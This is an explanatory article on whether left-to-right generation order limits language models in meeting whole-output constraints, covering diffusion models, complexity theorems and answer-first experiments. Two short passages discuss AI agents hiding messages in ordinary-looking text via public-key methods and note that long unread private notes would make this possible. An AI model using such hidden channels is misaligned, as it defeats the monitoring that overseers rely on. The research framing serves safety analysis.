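# Does the order in which a language model generates text limit its ability to satisfy constraints on the whole output?

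## Generation order and constraints on a whole output: the background

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Most language models generate text from left to right, one small piece at a time, and cannot change earlier pieces. But many requirements apply to the finished text. The total on an invoice has to match the items, every bracket in a computer program has to close, and a report's opening summary has to agree with the rest of the report. These requirements are called global constraints, because whether the text meets them depends on distant parts of the output or on all of it. Researchers disagree about whether generation order prevents language models from meeting global constraints, and several groups have built models that generate text in other orders.

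### Tokens and the chain rule

The small pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model picks them from a fixed vocabulary. That of iLLaDA, a model which Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) presented in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, holds 155,136 tokens. A left-to-right model reads the text so far and computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, all of them adding up to 1. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole text x of L tokens is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

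p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The upright bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, treats as central to next-token prediction. The rule is an exact identity and assumes nothing about language.

The probability of a text can be factorised in any order. For two variables, the definition of conditional probability gives both p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) and p(a, b) = p(b) · p(a | b). The same holds for longer texts, so a text of L tokens has L! factorisations (3,628,800 for ten tokens), all of which give the same probability. An ideal generator that wrote the last word first would therefore produce every text as often as an ideal left-to-right generator.

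Generation order, the order in which a model fixes the tokens of its output, therefore does not, in principle, rule out any distribution over outputs. But it changes which conditional probabilities the model needs, and some of these are much harder than others to compute or to learn from examples.

*Order Matters* (2015) observed that any order should work for a sufficiently powerful model, but found that the order of the output still played a key role in training. *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models* (2022) explains that true conditional probabilities multiply to the same result in any order, but a trained model's estimates need not. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, measured this disagreement in LLaDA-2.1-mini, a model that can score a text in many orders. Yao used the same 1,000 web passages throughout and varied only the order in which the model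 uncovered their tokens, within blocks of 32. The average log-probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 when the least expected token came first, which is a factor of about 1.6 in probability per token on average. The second order is artificial because it requires knowing the passage in advance, so this difference is an extreme case and not the usual effect of changing the order.

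More data would not always close such a gap. Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) proved this in *OrderGPT* for a chain of variables in which each depends directly on its neighbour. A model of a certain size can exactly represent every prediction from one neighbour to the next. A random order sometimes skips a neighbour, which requires a longer-range prediction that a model of that size cannot represent. The model's average loss under a random order therefore stays higher by a fixed margin, however much data it sees. Generating the chain backwards does not raise the loss in this example.

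### Three ways to generate

An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, each conditioned on the prompt and all earlier tokens, and never changes a token once written. In training, it learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so a text of L tokens provides L prediction problems. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives practical reasons for this order: neighbouring words are easier to predict than words at arbitrary places, and when a text is extended by one word, its new probability is the old one multiplied by the conditional probability of the added word. The usual criticism is that the model cannot revise earlier decisions in light of later ones. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) argue in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that this causes small early errors to compound into incoherence.

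A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them over several steps, in principle in any order. To train iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues draw a random fraction for each text, blank out each token with that probability, and have the network predict the missing tokens from the remaining tokens on both sides. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* that the number of prediction problems grows exponentially with length, because any set of positions may be blank. To generate text, iLLaDA appends a block of blanks to the prompt, predicts all of them at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, leaves the other positions blank and repeats. If the full block contains no end marker, the model appends another block. Generating blocks from left to right, with a flexible order inside each block, is called block diffusion. Keeping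 several tokens in one step is called parallel decoding. It saves time, but none of those tokens can depend on the others. Like an autoregressive model, a standard masked diffusion model never changes a token it has kept.

Coarse-to-fine generation first settles an outline or another abstract plan, then the detailed tokens. By the chain rule, p(x) = Σ p(z) · p(x | z), where z is the plan and the sum runs over all possible plans. The plan need not be in words. In *Next-Concept Modeling* (2026), Kumbong, Khare and colleagues train one network to compress a text into several levels of codes, from a short, coarse first level to a last level as long as the text. A second network then generates the codes level by level, producing all the codes in a level at once, and a decoder turns the result into tokens. In an older scheme that works directly on words, Ford, Duckworth and colleagues had a model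 write a template with gaps and then fill the gaps (*The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, 2018). The best template consisted of function words such as "the" and "of", with the content words left for the second pass, so it did not resemble a human writer's outline. Masked diffusion is also not coarse-to-fine by default. *When to Plan, When to Polish* (2026) points out that a mostly blank text shows the model isolated fragments, and that the number of blanks does not determine whether the model works at the scale of topics or of single words.

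### Generation, output and reasoning

Output order is the order of the tokens in the finished text. In a plain autoregressive model, it is the same as generation order. Reasoning order runs from premises to conclusions, or from items to their total, and the required layout may reverse it. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions business writing that puts the conclusion first, and data formats whose fixed field order puts a summary statistic before the data behind it.

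Yu and colleagues told models to print the answer to a mathematics problem before the working. The autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy relative to the usual layout, while the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost at most 14%. Although the answer stood at the top of the text, LLaDA filled it in late, at step 203 of 256 on average for the hardest formulas in the researchers' arithmetic benchmark. When they forced the same model to fill its blanks from left to right, the answer came at step 13. Filling in the answer late did not guarantee that it was right, since only one of LLaDA's answers to those hardest problems was correct. Training also matters, as Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from an autoregressive one, lost about 46% of its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems.

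### Kinds of constraint and kinds of success

People who verify software have long classified requirements by what an unfinished run can show about them. In the terms used in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a finite beginning of a run can prove that a "safety" property is violated or that a "guarantee" is met. Constraints on text fall into similar classes.

"Never use this word" is a prefix-checkable constraint because any violation can be detected from the text written so far, at the token that causes it. A generator that avoids that token has obeyed the rule up to that point.

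"Include a disclosure" is an obligation that can be met at any point before the text ends. No opening can violate it, and a missing disclosure can be confirmed only once the text is complete. Some obligations can also arise again after they have been met. In *AgentLTL*, a rule language for AI systems that call software tools, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the example of a rule that a citation must eventually follow every search, so each new search renews the obligation. Their system can block a forbidden call before it runs, but it can judge unmet obligations only at the end.

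A violation of a required count or total may be detectable partway through the output or only at the end. If a memo must contain exactly three recommendations, a fourth is an error as soon as it appears, but a shortage is certain only when the memo ends. When distant parts must agree, such as a summary and the chapters it summarises, the generator is free in whichever part it writes first but must make the other match it.

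A combination of constraints can make an output impossible to complete even if the generator has broken no rule so far. Sudoku, for example, requires a digit in every cell and forbids repeating a digit within a row, column or box. Repeats are easy to check for, but a half-filled grid with no repeats may still have no solution.

Success also has several meanings. Validity is whether an output satisfies the constraint. Fidelity is whether valid outputs appear with the same relative probabilities as in the unconstrained model. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the faithful distribution by taking the model's probabilities for complete outputs, setting those of invalid outputs to zero, and dividing the rest by their sum. A generator that prints the same correct form letter every time has perfect validity but almost no fidelity. The commonly used method of blocking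 invalid tokens one step at a time ensures validity but in general distorts the relative probabilities of valid outputs.

An output can have a perfect format but low quality, meaning that it serves its purpose poorly. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a small model to book a 30-minute meeting with someone named Leo. With the format enforced during generation, the model produced a valid calendar entry with the right date, time, guest and topic, but a length of 180 minutes instead of 30. Across 200 such requests, every entry was valid whether Ray enforced the format or only asked for it in the prompt, but 48.0% of entries were correct with enforcement and 91.5% without. Ray studied models of at most about 3 billion parameters, and one of them became more accurate under enforcement on a different set of tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in large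 models.

### An invoice in two orders

Suppose an invoice lists three prices and their total. Each price is independently 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so each of the 27 possible lists has probability 1/27.

If the prices come first, the model only has to give each value a probability of 1/3 at each of the first three steps. At the last step, it has to add the prices and give the correct total a probability of 1.

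If the total comes first, the model has to begin with the distribution of sums. The totals from 3 to 9 arise from 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 lists respectively. A total of 6 therefore has probability 7/27: it comes from the six arrangements of 1, 2 and 3, and from 2, 2, 2. Once the model has written 6, the prices are no longer equally likely. Two of the seven lists begin with 1, three with 2 and two with 3, so the first price has probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. After a first price of 2, the second can still be 1, 2 or 3, at 1/3 each; after a 1 or a 3, only two values remain possible, at 1/2 each. Subtraction gives the last price. For the invoice with prices 2, 3, 1 and total 6, the steps compare like this:

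| Step | Prices first | Probability | Total first | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first price 2 | 1/3 | total 6 | 7/27 |
| 2 | second price 3 | 1/3 | first price 2 | 3/7 |
| 3 | third price 1 | 1/3 | second price 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | total 6 | 1 | third price 1 | 1 |

The probabilities in each column multiply to 1/27, as the chain rule requires. The constraint is the same, but the computation needed to satisfy it now comes at the start.

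The order also changes the effect of a mistake. If a model writes the prices first and adds them incorrectly, the invoice is invalid. If it writes the total first, it might wrongly give all seven totals the same probability and then fill in the prices correctly. Every invoice would be valid, but one in seven would total 3 instead of one in 27, which is a failure of fidelity. A model that writes the total first can also reach a point where no last price is valid. If it writes a total of 6 and then ignores it, giving each possible value a probability of 1/3 for the next two prices, this happens in two attempts out of nine, because prices of 1 and 1 require a last price of 4, and prices of 3 and 3 require 0. Parallel decoding is riskier still. If a masked diffusion model filled all four blanks in one step, with exactly the right probabilities for each blank taken alone, the total would match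 the prices in only 141 cases out of 729, or 19%.

The extra work in this example is modest. Twenty prices allow about 3.5 billion lists but only 41 different totals, and a short program can compute the probability of each total by adding one price at a time. Other constraints have no such shortcut, such as when the later text must match a cryptographic hash the model has already written. A model that could work out the later text privately before writing the total or the hash would avoid the difficulty in both cases.

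### Five positions

Some researchers argue that left-to-right order limits a model because it must commit to early tokens before it has computed what the later ones require. Others reply that a fixed order is enough if the model can first write notes, such as reasoning or a draft, which need not be part of the output. Kim and colleagues argue that the model should choose its own order, starting with the blanks it is most certain about. Supporters of coarse-to-fine generation want the model to settle the outline before the details. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Powerful Ways to Generate* that the ability to change, insert or delete tokens after writing them matters more than the order in which they first appear.

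## The case that left-to-right generation is a real limit

A left-to-right model needs only a short calculation to write an invoice's total before its prices. The strongest case against left-to-right generation is that some other constraints require a calculation that no model of feasible size can do, however well trained, even though a program that wrote the parts in a different order could easily produce the same texts. Theorems from 2021 and 2026 prove forms of this claim. The arguments that first drew attention to the subject were weaker.

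### Accumulating errors and missing plans

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the best-known early argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, the probability of being correct is about 0.37 for a 1,000-token answer and below 0.01 for a 5,000-token answer. LeCun's slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

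That condition is doubtful. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. In practice errors may well cluster, since a model that misreads a question can get hundreds of tokens wrong for one reason. If a model made all its errors in one text out of ten, the other nine would be correct at any length. Miranda proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that a text can go off track and later return. If a text on track leaves it with a probability of 0.1% per token, and a text off track returns with a probability of 1%, the share of texts on track settles at about 91% instead of falling towards zero. This hypothesis suits a chain of reasoning, which can correct an earlier slip, better than an invoice that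 begins with the total, where later text can't fix a wrong figure.

The argument also has little to do with order. The same formula applies to a masked diffusion model that keeps one token per step, because that model also makes n irreversible choices. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) say in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that accumulating errors would only show that a model fails to carry out a plan while writing. The model may still have learned a good plan, which a surrounding program could recover by checking each step and backtracking. They instead criticize training, which they argue can fail to teach planning at all on some path-finding tasks.

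The other early argument was that next-token prediction lacks planning. Bubeck and colleagues made it in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), based on failures of OpenAI's GPT-4. Newport describes two of these failures in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*. One task was to write a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to end with "Crowd the across voice his heard I." The other task was to change one term of a sum to reach a new total. Both tasks constrain the whole output, and an early choice decides whether a good ending exists. But a few failures of one model from 2023 cannot establish a limit on all left-to-right models, and newer models provide contrary evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters prepare a rhyme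 before they write the line that ends with it, although it found no strong sign that the rhyme affects the words leading up to it.

### Next-token probabilities that are too hard to compute

In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved a result about all models that compute every next-token probability in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The number of parameters may also grow polynomially with length, and training may use unlimited data and computation.

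The hard texts in the proof consist of a logical formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfies it. An example is "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" followed by 1101, which makes A, B and D true and C false. Anyone can check such a text quickly by putting the values into the formula. Finding values that satisfy a given formula is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time method.

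A left-to-right model with the right probabilities could decide whether any formula F is satisfiable. Suppose the model writes the longer formula "not A, or F", where A is a new variable that comes first in the list of values. This formula always has a solution, because A can be false, but it has a solution with A true only if F has a solution. The probability that the next token is "true" is therefore above zero exactly when F is satisfiable. Unless small circuits can solve satisfiability at every length, which few computer scientists believe, the model would need more than polynomially many parameters or steps.

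Lin and colleagues also proved that the difficulty extends beyond exact probabilities. No such model gives positive probability to all the valid texts and no others, and none approximates all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, even with the help of randomness. An energy-based model, which scores complete texts, can represent the distribution easily, but drawing a text from it may take very long. An autoregressive model that generates hidden tokens before the visible text can also represent the distribution, but nobody can efficiently compute the probability it gives to a particular text. Generating hidden tokens after the visible text does not expand what the model can represent.

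There are two objections to these theorems. First, the theorems rest on the hardest formulas, which might rarely occur, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of easily checked texts cause the same problem. Second, a generator can draw a token without knowing its probability. A program can flip coins, run a long computation on the result and print the output, without any way of calculating how likely that output was.

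### Generating without hidden memory

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) answer both objections in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. They assume only that a model can draw each token efficiently, and their hard cases are typical texts from the distribution.

They represent generation as a "sequential sampler", a series of randomised circuits, one for each token. Each circuit receives all the earlier tokens and up to k bits of private state from the circuit before it, then uses fresh random bits to produce the next token and a new private state. A sampler with k = 0 is stateless. The prompt and the trained parameters can be part of the circuits, whose only restriction is that their size must be polynomial in the length of the output. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is stateless in this sense. The intermediate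 results it stores between tokens don't count as private state because it could recompute all of them from the visible text.

An example that Arnon and colleagues credit to Wu (2023) shows why the missing memory matters. Suppose each text is a number followed by its prime factors. An ordinary program can pick two primes, say 89 and 97, and keep them in memory while it prints their product, so it prints 8633, 89, 97. A stateless sampler has no such memory. Once it has printed 8633, the next circuit receives only those digits and has to find the factors from them. This is easy for four digits but infeasible for many hundreds unless an efficient factoring method exists.

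The same holds for any one-way function, which is a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Let X be a random string of n bits, and let each text be f(X) followed by X. Suppose an efficient stateless sampler produced these texts faithfully. Anyone could then invert f at a value y by giving the sampler y as the beginning of a text. Because the sampler has no private state, it would continue exactly as if it had written y itself, with an input that f maps to y. This contradicts the assumption that f is hard to invert.

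The proof also covers approximate samplers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how far the sampler's distribution is from the intended one. If this divergence is D, the method just described inverts f with probability at least 2^(−D). If f is one-way, that probability must be below 1/n for large n, so D must exceed log₂ n.

This is a limit on fidelity, not validity. A sampler for the factoring texts could avoid every mistake by using only numbers that are easy to factor, so the difficulty appears only when the outputs must cover the full range of pairs. Left-to-right order causes the failure only when the generator may choose both parts and has to print f(X) first. If the prompt supplies f(X) and asks for X, every efficient generator would have to invert f, whatever its order.

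### Apparent and real uncertainty

Arnon and colleagues also give a general test, based on pseudoentropy, for which distributions a stateless left-to-right sampler can produce. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a random text, in bits, while pseudoentropy measures how uncertain the text appears to an observer with limited computing power. For example, if only one X produces a given value f(X), then f(X) determines X, but X may still appear uncertain to an observer who knows f(X) and lacks the computing power to invert f.

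The test adds up the apparent uncertainty of every token, given the true tokens before it, and subtracts the real entropy of the whole text. An efficient stateless sampler with small error exists if and only if the difference is small. Vadhan and Zheng (2012) discovered the connection, and Arnon and colleagues turned it into a theorem about generation. The theorem covers even circuits built with full knowledge of the target distribution, so if the difference is large, better training cannot help.

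Pseudorandom generators can make the gap between real and apparent entropy arbitrarily large. A generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string, the string has at most 256 bits of real entropy. But to any efficient observer who has seen the earlier bits, each new bit looks like a fair coin toss, so the apparent entropy is a million bits. A model that wrote backwards could easily produce f(X) followed by X, since it would write X first. For the pseudorandom string, no order fixed in advance is enough, because the bits look just as random in any such order.

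### The cost of doing without private state

A program that stores the 256-bit seed can easily print the string. Arnon and colleagues therefore studied how much private memory a left-to-right sampler needs before it gains a real advantage over a stateless one. They proved that a stateless sampler can imitate one with k bits of private state if the stateless sampler's circuits are larger by a factor of roughly 2^k, along with polynomial factors for the length, the vocabulary and the permitted error.

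The stateless sampler does this by reconstructing plausible private states from the visible text. For each new token, it runs the original first circuit many times and keeps the states from runs that produced the actual first token. It feeds samples of these states into the second circuit, again keeps the states from runs that match the text, and repeats this up to the current position. It then picks one of the remaining states and uses it to draw the next token. The number of runs has to grow with the number of possible states. Ten bits of state multiply the work by about a thousand, which is often practical, but 256 bits multiply it by about 10⁷⁷.

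A few bits of hidden memory therefore add little to what a model can efficiently generate, but hundreds of bits could add a great deal. The second claim is less certain, because Arnon and colleagues proved that a factor of about 2^k is unavoidable only for methods that estimate the distribution of states from independent samples. They did not rule out a more efficient imitation, although for a pseudorandom generator the obvious alternative is to search through all the seeds. A single token from a vocabulary the size of iLLaDA's can carry about 17 bits, so a hundred hidden tokens could hold more than 1,700. Notes written before the answer are therefore the natural way around the theorems.

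### Inserting tokens

A model can also gain power without hidden memory if it can choose where to write. An "insertional sampler" adds one token per step anywhere in the text, and its only memory is the unfinished text. For the factoring texts, it writes the primes first and then inserts their product in front of them. Stern and colleagues built such a model, the Insertion Transformer, in 2019.

Writing backwards would solve that case too. To show that insertion can beat every fixed order, Arnon and colleagues built a special pseudorandom generator whose output an insertional sampler can produce exactly. It works as follows, with small numbers for illustration (a secure version would need a much longer seed):

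1. The sampler writes 400 random bits, which form 20 groups of 20. Each group has either an even or an odd number of ones, and these 20 parities serve as the seed.
2. It appends 800 bits from an ordinary pseudorandom generator that starts from this seed. It needs no private memory, because it can work out the seed again from the first 400 bits at every step.
3. It inserts a fresh random bit next to each of the first 400 bits, choosing at random between the place before it and the place after it.

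The text now begins with 400 pairs. In a pair such as 00 or 11, the original bit is obvious. In 01 or 10, it could be either bit, and one such pair is enough to hide the parity of its group. The probability that at least one group lacks such a pair is at most 20 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.002%. The seed was readable during the writing, but the finished text therefore hides it and looks random, so no efficient stateless sampler with a fixed order can produce the text faithfully.

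A model that fills in blanks instead of inserting text could do the same by filling one randomly chosen position in each pair, then the pseudorandom bits, then the remaining blanks. The method depends on the order varying at random and being impossible to recover from the finished text.

Flexible order has limits too. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, Arnon and colleagues constructed texts that an ordinary program can generate efficiently but a stateless insertional sampler cannot. They spread X and f(X) over all the tokens so that any half of the tokens determines f(X), while the parts of X in that half carry no information about X. A sampler that has written half the text has therefore fixed f(X) without fixing X, and must invert f to finish. The construction needs a vocabulary that grows exponentially with the length of the text, and whether a smaller one would work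 is an open question. The result suggests that the basic limit is a lack of memory. Order matters so much for stateless generators because the visible text is their only memory.

### Do everyday constraints resemble the hard cases?

The theorems of Arnon and colleagues assume that the model has no large private state, that it must produce the text in a prescribed layout, and that one-way functions exist. The last assumption is safe enough in practice, since most modern cryptography depends on it, but the other two often fail. If a system lets the model write the factors first and then moves the product to the front, the difficulty disappears. Yang, Zhou and colleagues showed that an autoregressive model can imitate other orders if it outputs each token with its position and a later step arranges them, which the sequential sampler in the theorems is not allowed to do. The theorems also describe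 what happens as texts grow longer, without giving a length at which the difficulty must begin.

A constraint resembles the hard cases only if a later part of the text determines an earlier part and is hard to work out from it. Most requirements on business documents are not like this. If the total comes first, a short calculation can split it into suitable prices. Many different chapters could fit a given summary, so a writer who starts with the summary can usually make the chapters agree with it.

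Some realistic texts open with something that depends on what follows. A teacher who wants an equation with whole-number solutions normally picks the solutions first and derives the equation, although the equation comes first on the page. A file may have to open with a cryptographic checksum of its own contents, and a timetable may follow a statement of how few rooms it needs. A model can often meet such a constraint by choosing an easy case, which does no harm in an exam question but defeats the purpose of encryption, where the output has to be unpredictable. Arnon and colleagues prove that samplers with little private state cannot faithfully produce fresh messages encrypted with a public key, even when they have the key and the message. They also prove a related result that they think could benefit safety, which is that AI agents with little private state and no shared secret could not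 use public-key methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

A more modest limit probably matters more for ordinary documents. Lin and colleagues note that most architectures do only a bounded or linear amount of work per token, so a calculation that is trivial for a computer can still be too long for a network to finish before it writes the next token. The model can spread the calculation over many tokens only if it writes the working before the answer. Explaining this kind of failure doesn't require a theorem about one-way functions, and a larger or better-trained model might avoid it.

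### Experiments with the answer first

Yu and colleagues tested this more modest limit with answer-first experiments. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B in both layouts on GSM8K (school mathematics), Math500 (harder mathematics) and their own benchmark, ReasonOrderQA.

Each of the 1,000 problems in ReasonOrderQA hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, most of which is irrelevant. The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula. This table gives the accuracy of Qwen and of LLaDA, which Yu and colleagues ran with several rules for choosing the next blank:

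| Model and rule | Working first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, highest top probability first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, largest lead over the second candidate first | 74.7% | 60.0% | 19.7% |
| LLaDA-8B, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 9.8% |
| LLaDA-8B, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15.0% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26.3% |

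On GSM8K, LLaDA reached about 55% with either layout, while Qwen reached about 23% with the answer first. On Math500, the figures were about 20% and 15%. Dream usually fell in between, with gaps of 46% on GSM8K, 11% on Math500 and 16% on ReasonOrderQA. Yu and colleagues suspect that Dream inherited some dependence on order from the autoregressive model it was built on.

The paper's best-known figures, a relative drop of up to 67% for Qwen and at most 14% for LLaDA, don't match its table, which gives 68% and 17%. They would match if they were differences in percentage points, which on ReasonOrderQA are about 62 for Qwen and 12 for LLaDA under its standard rule. LLaDA's gap on GSM8K also suggests that the paper reports some percentage-point differences as percentages. The paper gives this gap once as 2% and once as a relative drop of 4%, and a fall of two points from about 55% is a relative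 drop of about 4%. Dream's gaps are probably percentage points as well.

On either reading, Qwen loses far more accuracy than LLaDA when the answer comes first. But when Qwen writes its working first, it is at least 17 points more accurate than LLaDA under any rule and in either layout. The diffusion model is the better choice on this benchmark only if the answer must come first and the system can neither rearrange the text nor let the model reason beforehand.

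The LLaDA results also let us estimate how much of the difference comes from order. With the answer first, LLaDA scored 57.3% under its standard rule and 47.2% when it had to fill its blanks from left to right. The network was the same, so about 10 points come from the order. The other 18 points, which separate left-to-right LLaDA from Qwen, must have another cause, such as how the two models were trained or the way LLaDA predicts the whole output at every step.

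How long LLaDA waited before it fixed the answer depended on the formula. Its average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 for the easiest formulas to about 0.55 for the hardest, and the standard rule leaves uncertain blanks for later. The output had 256 tokens, and LLaDA fixed one per step:

| Formula | Range of numbers | Answer complete at step, left to right | Answer complete at step, standard rule | Accuracy, answer first, standard rule |
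|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 1–20 | 10.0 | 10.1 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | 1–50 | 10.1 | 12.8 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | 1–100 | 11.9 | 63.1 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 1–100 | 13.4 | 203.1 | about 1% |

The first two formulas make up 63% of the benchmark and, by these approximate figures, account for about four fifths of LLaDA's correct answers. For these formulas, LLaDA typically settled on the answer after writing only about a dozen tokens, so most of its correct answers did not depend on finishing the working first. Delaying the answer seems to have helped mainly with the third formula, where accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end. The differences were smaller on Math500, where LLaDA completed the answer at around step 49 for the two easiest levels and between steps 68 and 73 for the others.

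Yu and colleagues identify two conditions under which the advantage weakens. The first is that the answer is about as easy to predict as the steps that lead to it. For X + Y − Z, finding the numbers and combining them seem about equally hard for the model, so its confidence does not lead it to leave the answer until last. Accuracy stopped improving after about step 20, and the model could not change answers it had already generated. The second is that the model can hardly solve the problem at all, as happened with LLaDA on the fourth formula.

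The second condition is a long output. When the row of blanks had 64 positions, LLaDA's provisional predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps. With 256 positions, which is still less than a page of ordinary prose, this took 87, 49, 63 and 20 steps for the first through fourth formulas, and accuracy improved less afterwards. Harder problems need more room for working, but the extra room made it harder for the model to tell which blanks to fill first.

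## The case that a fixed order is enough if the model can write notes first

The factoring theorem applies only to a model that has to start its output with the product and can't work elsewhere first. Supporters of left-to-right generation therefore reply that a model can write notes in whatever order suits the problem, then copy the result into the required layout. Reasoning models do this when they generate "thinking" before the answer. The reply is correct in theory, but whether it holds in practice depends on how long the notes must be and how well the model uses them.

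### Notes as memory

A model with notes can produce the text "8633, 89, 97" as follows:

1. It draws two numbers at random in its notes, checks that each is prime, and keeps 89 and 97.
2. It multiplies them, still in the notes: 89 × 100 is 8,900, 89 × 3 is 267, and the difference is 8,633.
3. It starts the answer with 8633 and copies the two primes after it.

The model still generates every token from left to right. A surrounding program then deletes the notes, so the finished text has the required layout even though the model found the factors first.

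Notes give the model more private state than the theorems of Arnon and colleagues allow. Their results on pseudorandom strings and public-key encryption cover samplers whose private state grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. For a text of a million tokens, that logarithm is about 20 bits, little more than one token can carry. A product that is hard to factor might need two primes of 309 digits each, about 2,050 bits in total, which fit in a few hundred tokens of notes.

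The same method works for any text that an ordinary program can generate efficiently. The model carries out the program's steps in its notes, including the random choices, and then copies out the result. It needs enough room for the notes and must perform each step reliably. Notes still provide no shortcut for factoring a product given in the prompt.

Private notes also have a drawback for safety, because long notes that nobody reads would remove the obstacle to hiding messages by public-key methods.

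### Imitating any order with positions and tokens

In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang and colleagues prove that a left-to-right model can reproduce the whole generation process of a masked diffusion model that fills one blank per step in any order. The left-to-right model uses a similar network and writes each token together with its position.

In the invoice example, the total comes first, followed by three prices. A diffusion model might fill in the prices 2, 3 and 1, then the total, 6. The imitating model writes "position 2: 2, position 3: 3, position 4: 1, position 1: 6". Sorting these pairs by position gives 6, 2, 3, 1.

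The general construction has four parts:

1. The first layers of the network rebuild the half-filled text. For every position, they search the list of pairs for a matching position token. If they find one, they fetch the token written after it, and otherwise they treat the position as blank.
2. The next layers are the diffusion model's own. They receive the same half-filled text and so make the same predictions.
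3. Further layers compare the model's confidence at the remaining blanks, and the model writes the position where it is highest.
4. At the next step, the model writes the token that the diffusion model would have put there.

If the diffusion model's text has room for S tokens, including a prompt of n tokens and a separator, the imitation needs room for 2S − n − 1 tokens. With a 100-token prompt and S = 1,000, that is 1,899 tokens. The network also needs a few extra layers, but their number does not grow with the length of the text.

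The theorem isolates the effect of order, so it leaves out other differences between the two kinds of model. Unlike an ordinary autoregressive model, the imitating network can look in both directions and has a row of blanks after its text where it can do extra computation. The theorem lets the diffusion model fill only one blank per step, so it does not cover the time that parallel decoding saves. It also proves only that a suitable network exists, not that training would find one. There is some evidence that training can teach a useful order, since autoregressive models learned Sudoku far better when Kim and colleagues trained them on the order in which a solver fills the grid.

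The result does not contradict the sampling theorems, because a later step sorts the pairs. A model could also replace the sorting program by using the pairs as notes and then copying out the tokens in the right order, which would mean generating about three tokens for each token of output.

### How much a model can compute in its notes

A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro meets this definition when it generates text in a slightly extended way.

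The proof uses a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system reads the first few symbols, adds the output of the matching rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. Symbols can therefore travel from the front to the back repeatedly, which lets the rules reach every part of the string.

Schuurmans and colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. They then wrote a single prompt that led Gemini to apply every rule correctly when it always chose its most probable token.

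In this procedure, unlike normal text generation, the model reads a short window at the front of a long string while its output goes to the far end. For some rules, it also has to write two symbols instead of one. If every step added one symbol and deleted one, the string could never grow, so the memory could never exceed the length of the input.

Universality means that left-to-right generation can carry out any computable procedure. The procedure may still take too many steps to be practical, since a machine this small needs very many steps even for simple arithmetic. The result also does not show that a model will find the right procedure by itself, because Schuurmans and colleagues supplied all the rules.

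Yang and colleagues give a bound on what a model can compute with notes of a given length. If a model never erases tokens and has room for only S tokens, it cannot solve problems that take an ordinary sequential computer more than about S³ steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound applies to both autoregressive and masked diffusion models. With 100,000 tokens, it allows about 10¹⁵ steps, far more than any invoice or small school's timetable should need. A search of 10³⁰ steps would require about 10 billion tokens.

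### Training models to plan

Early attempts to make models plan added special tokens to their training data. *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) put a few planning tokens before each line of a worked solution to indicate what kind of step would follow.

They tried three ways to classify the steps. The simplest used the arithmetic operation in the line, such as addition. The other two grouped steps by the network's internal representations, one with a standard clustering method and the other with a small additional network. They then trained language models on the labelled solutions, so that the models learned to write the planning tokens themselves.

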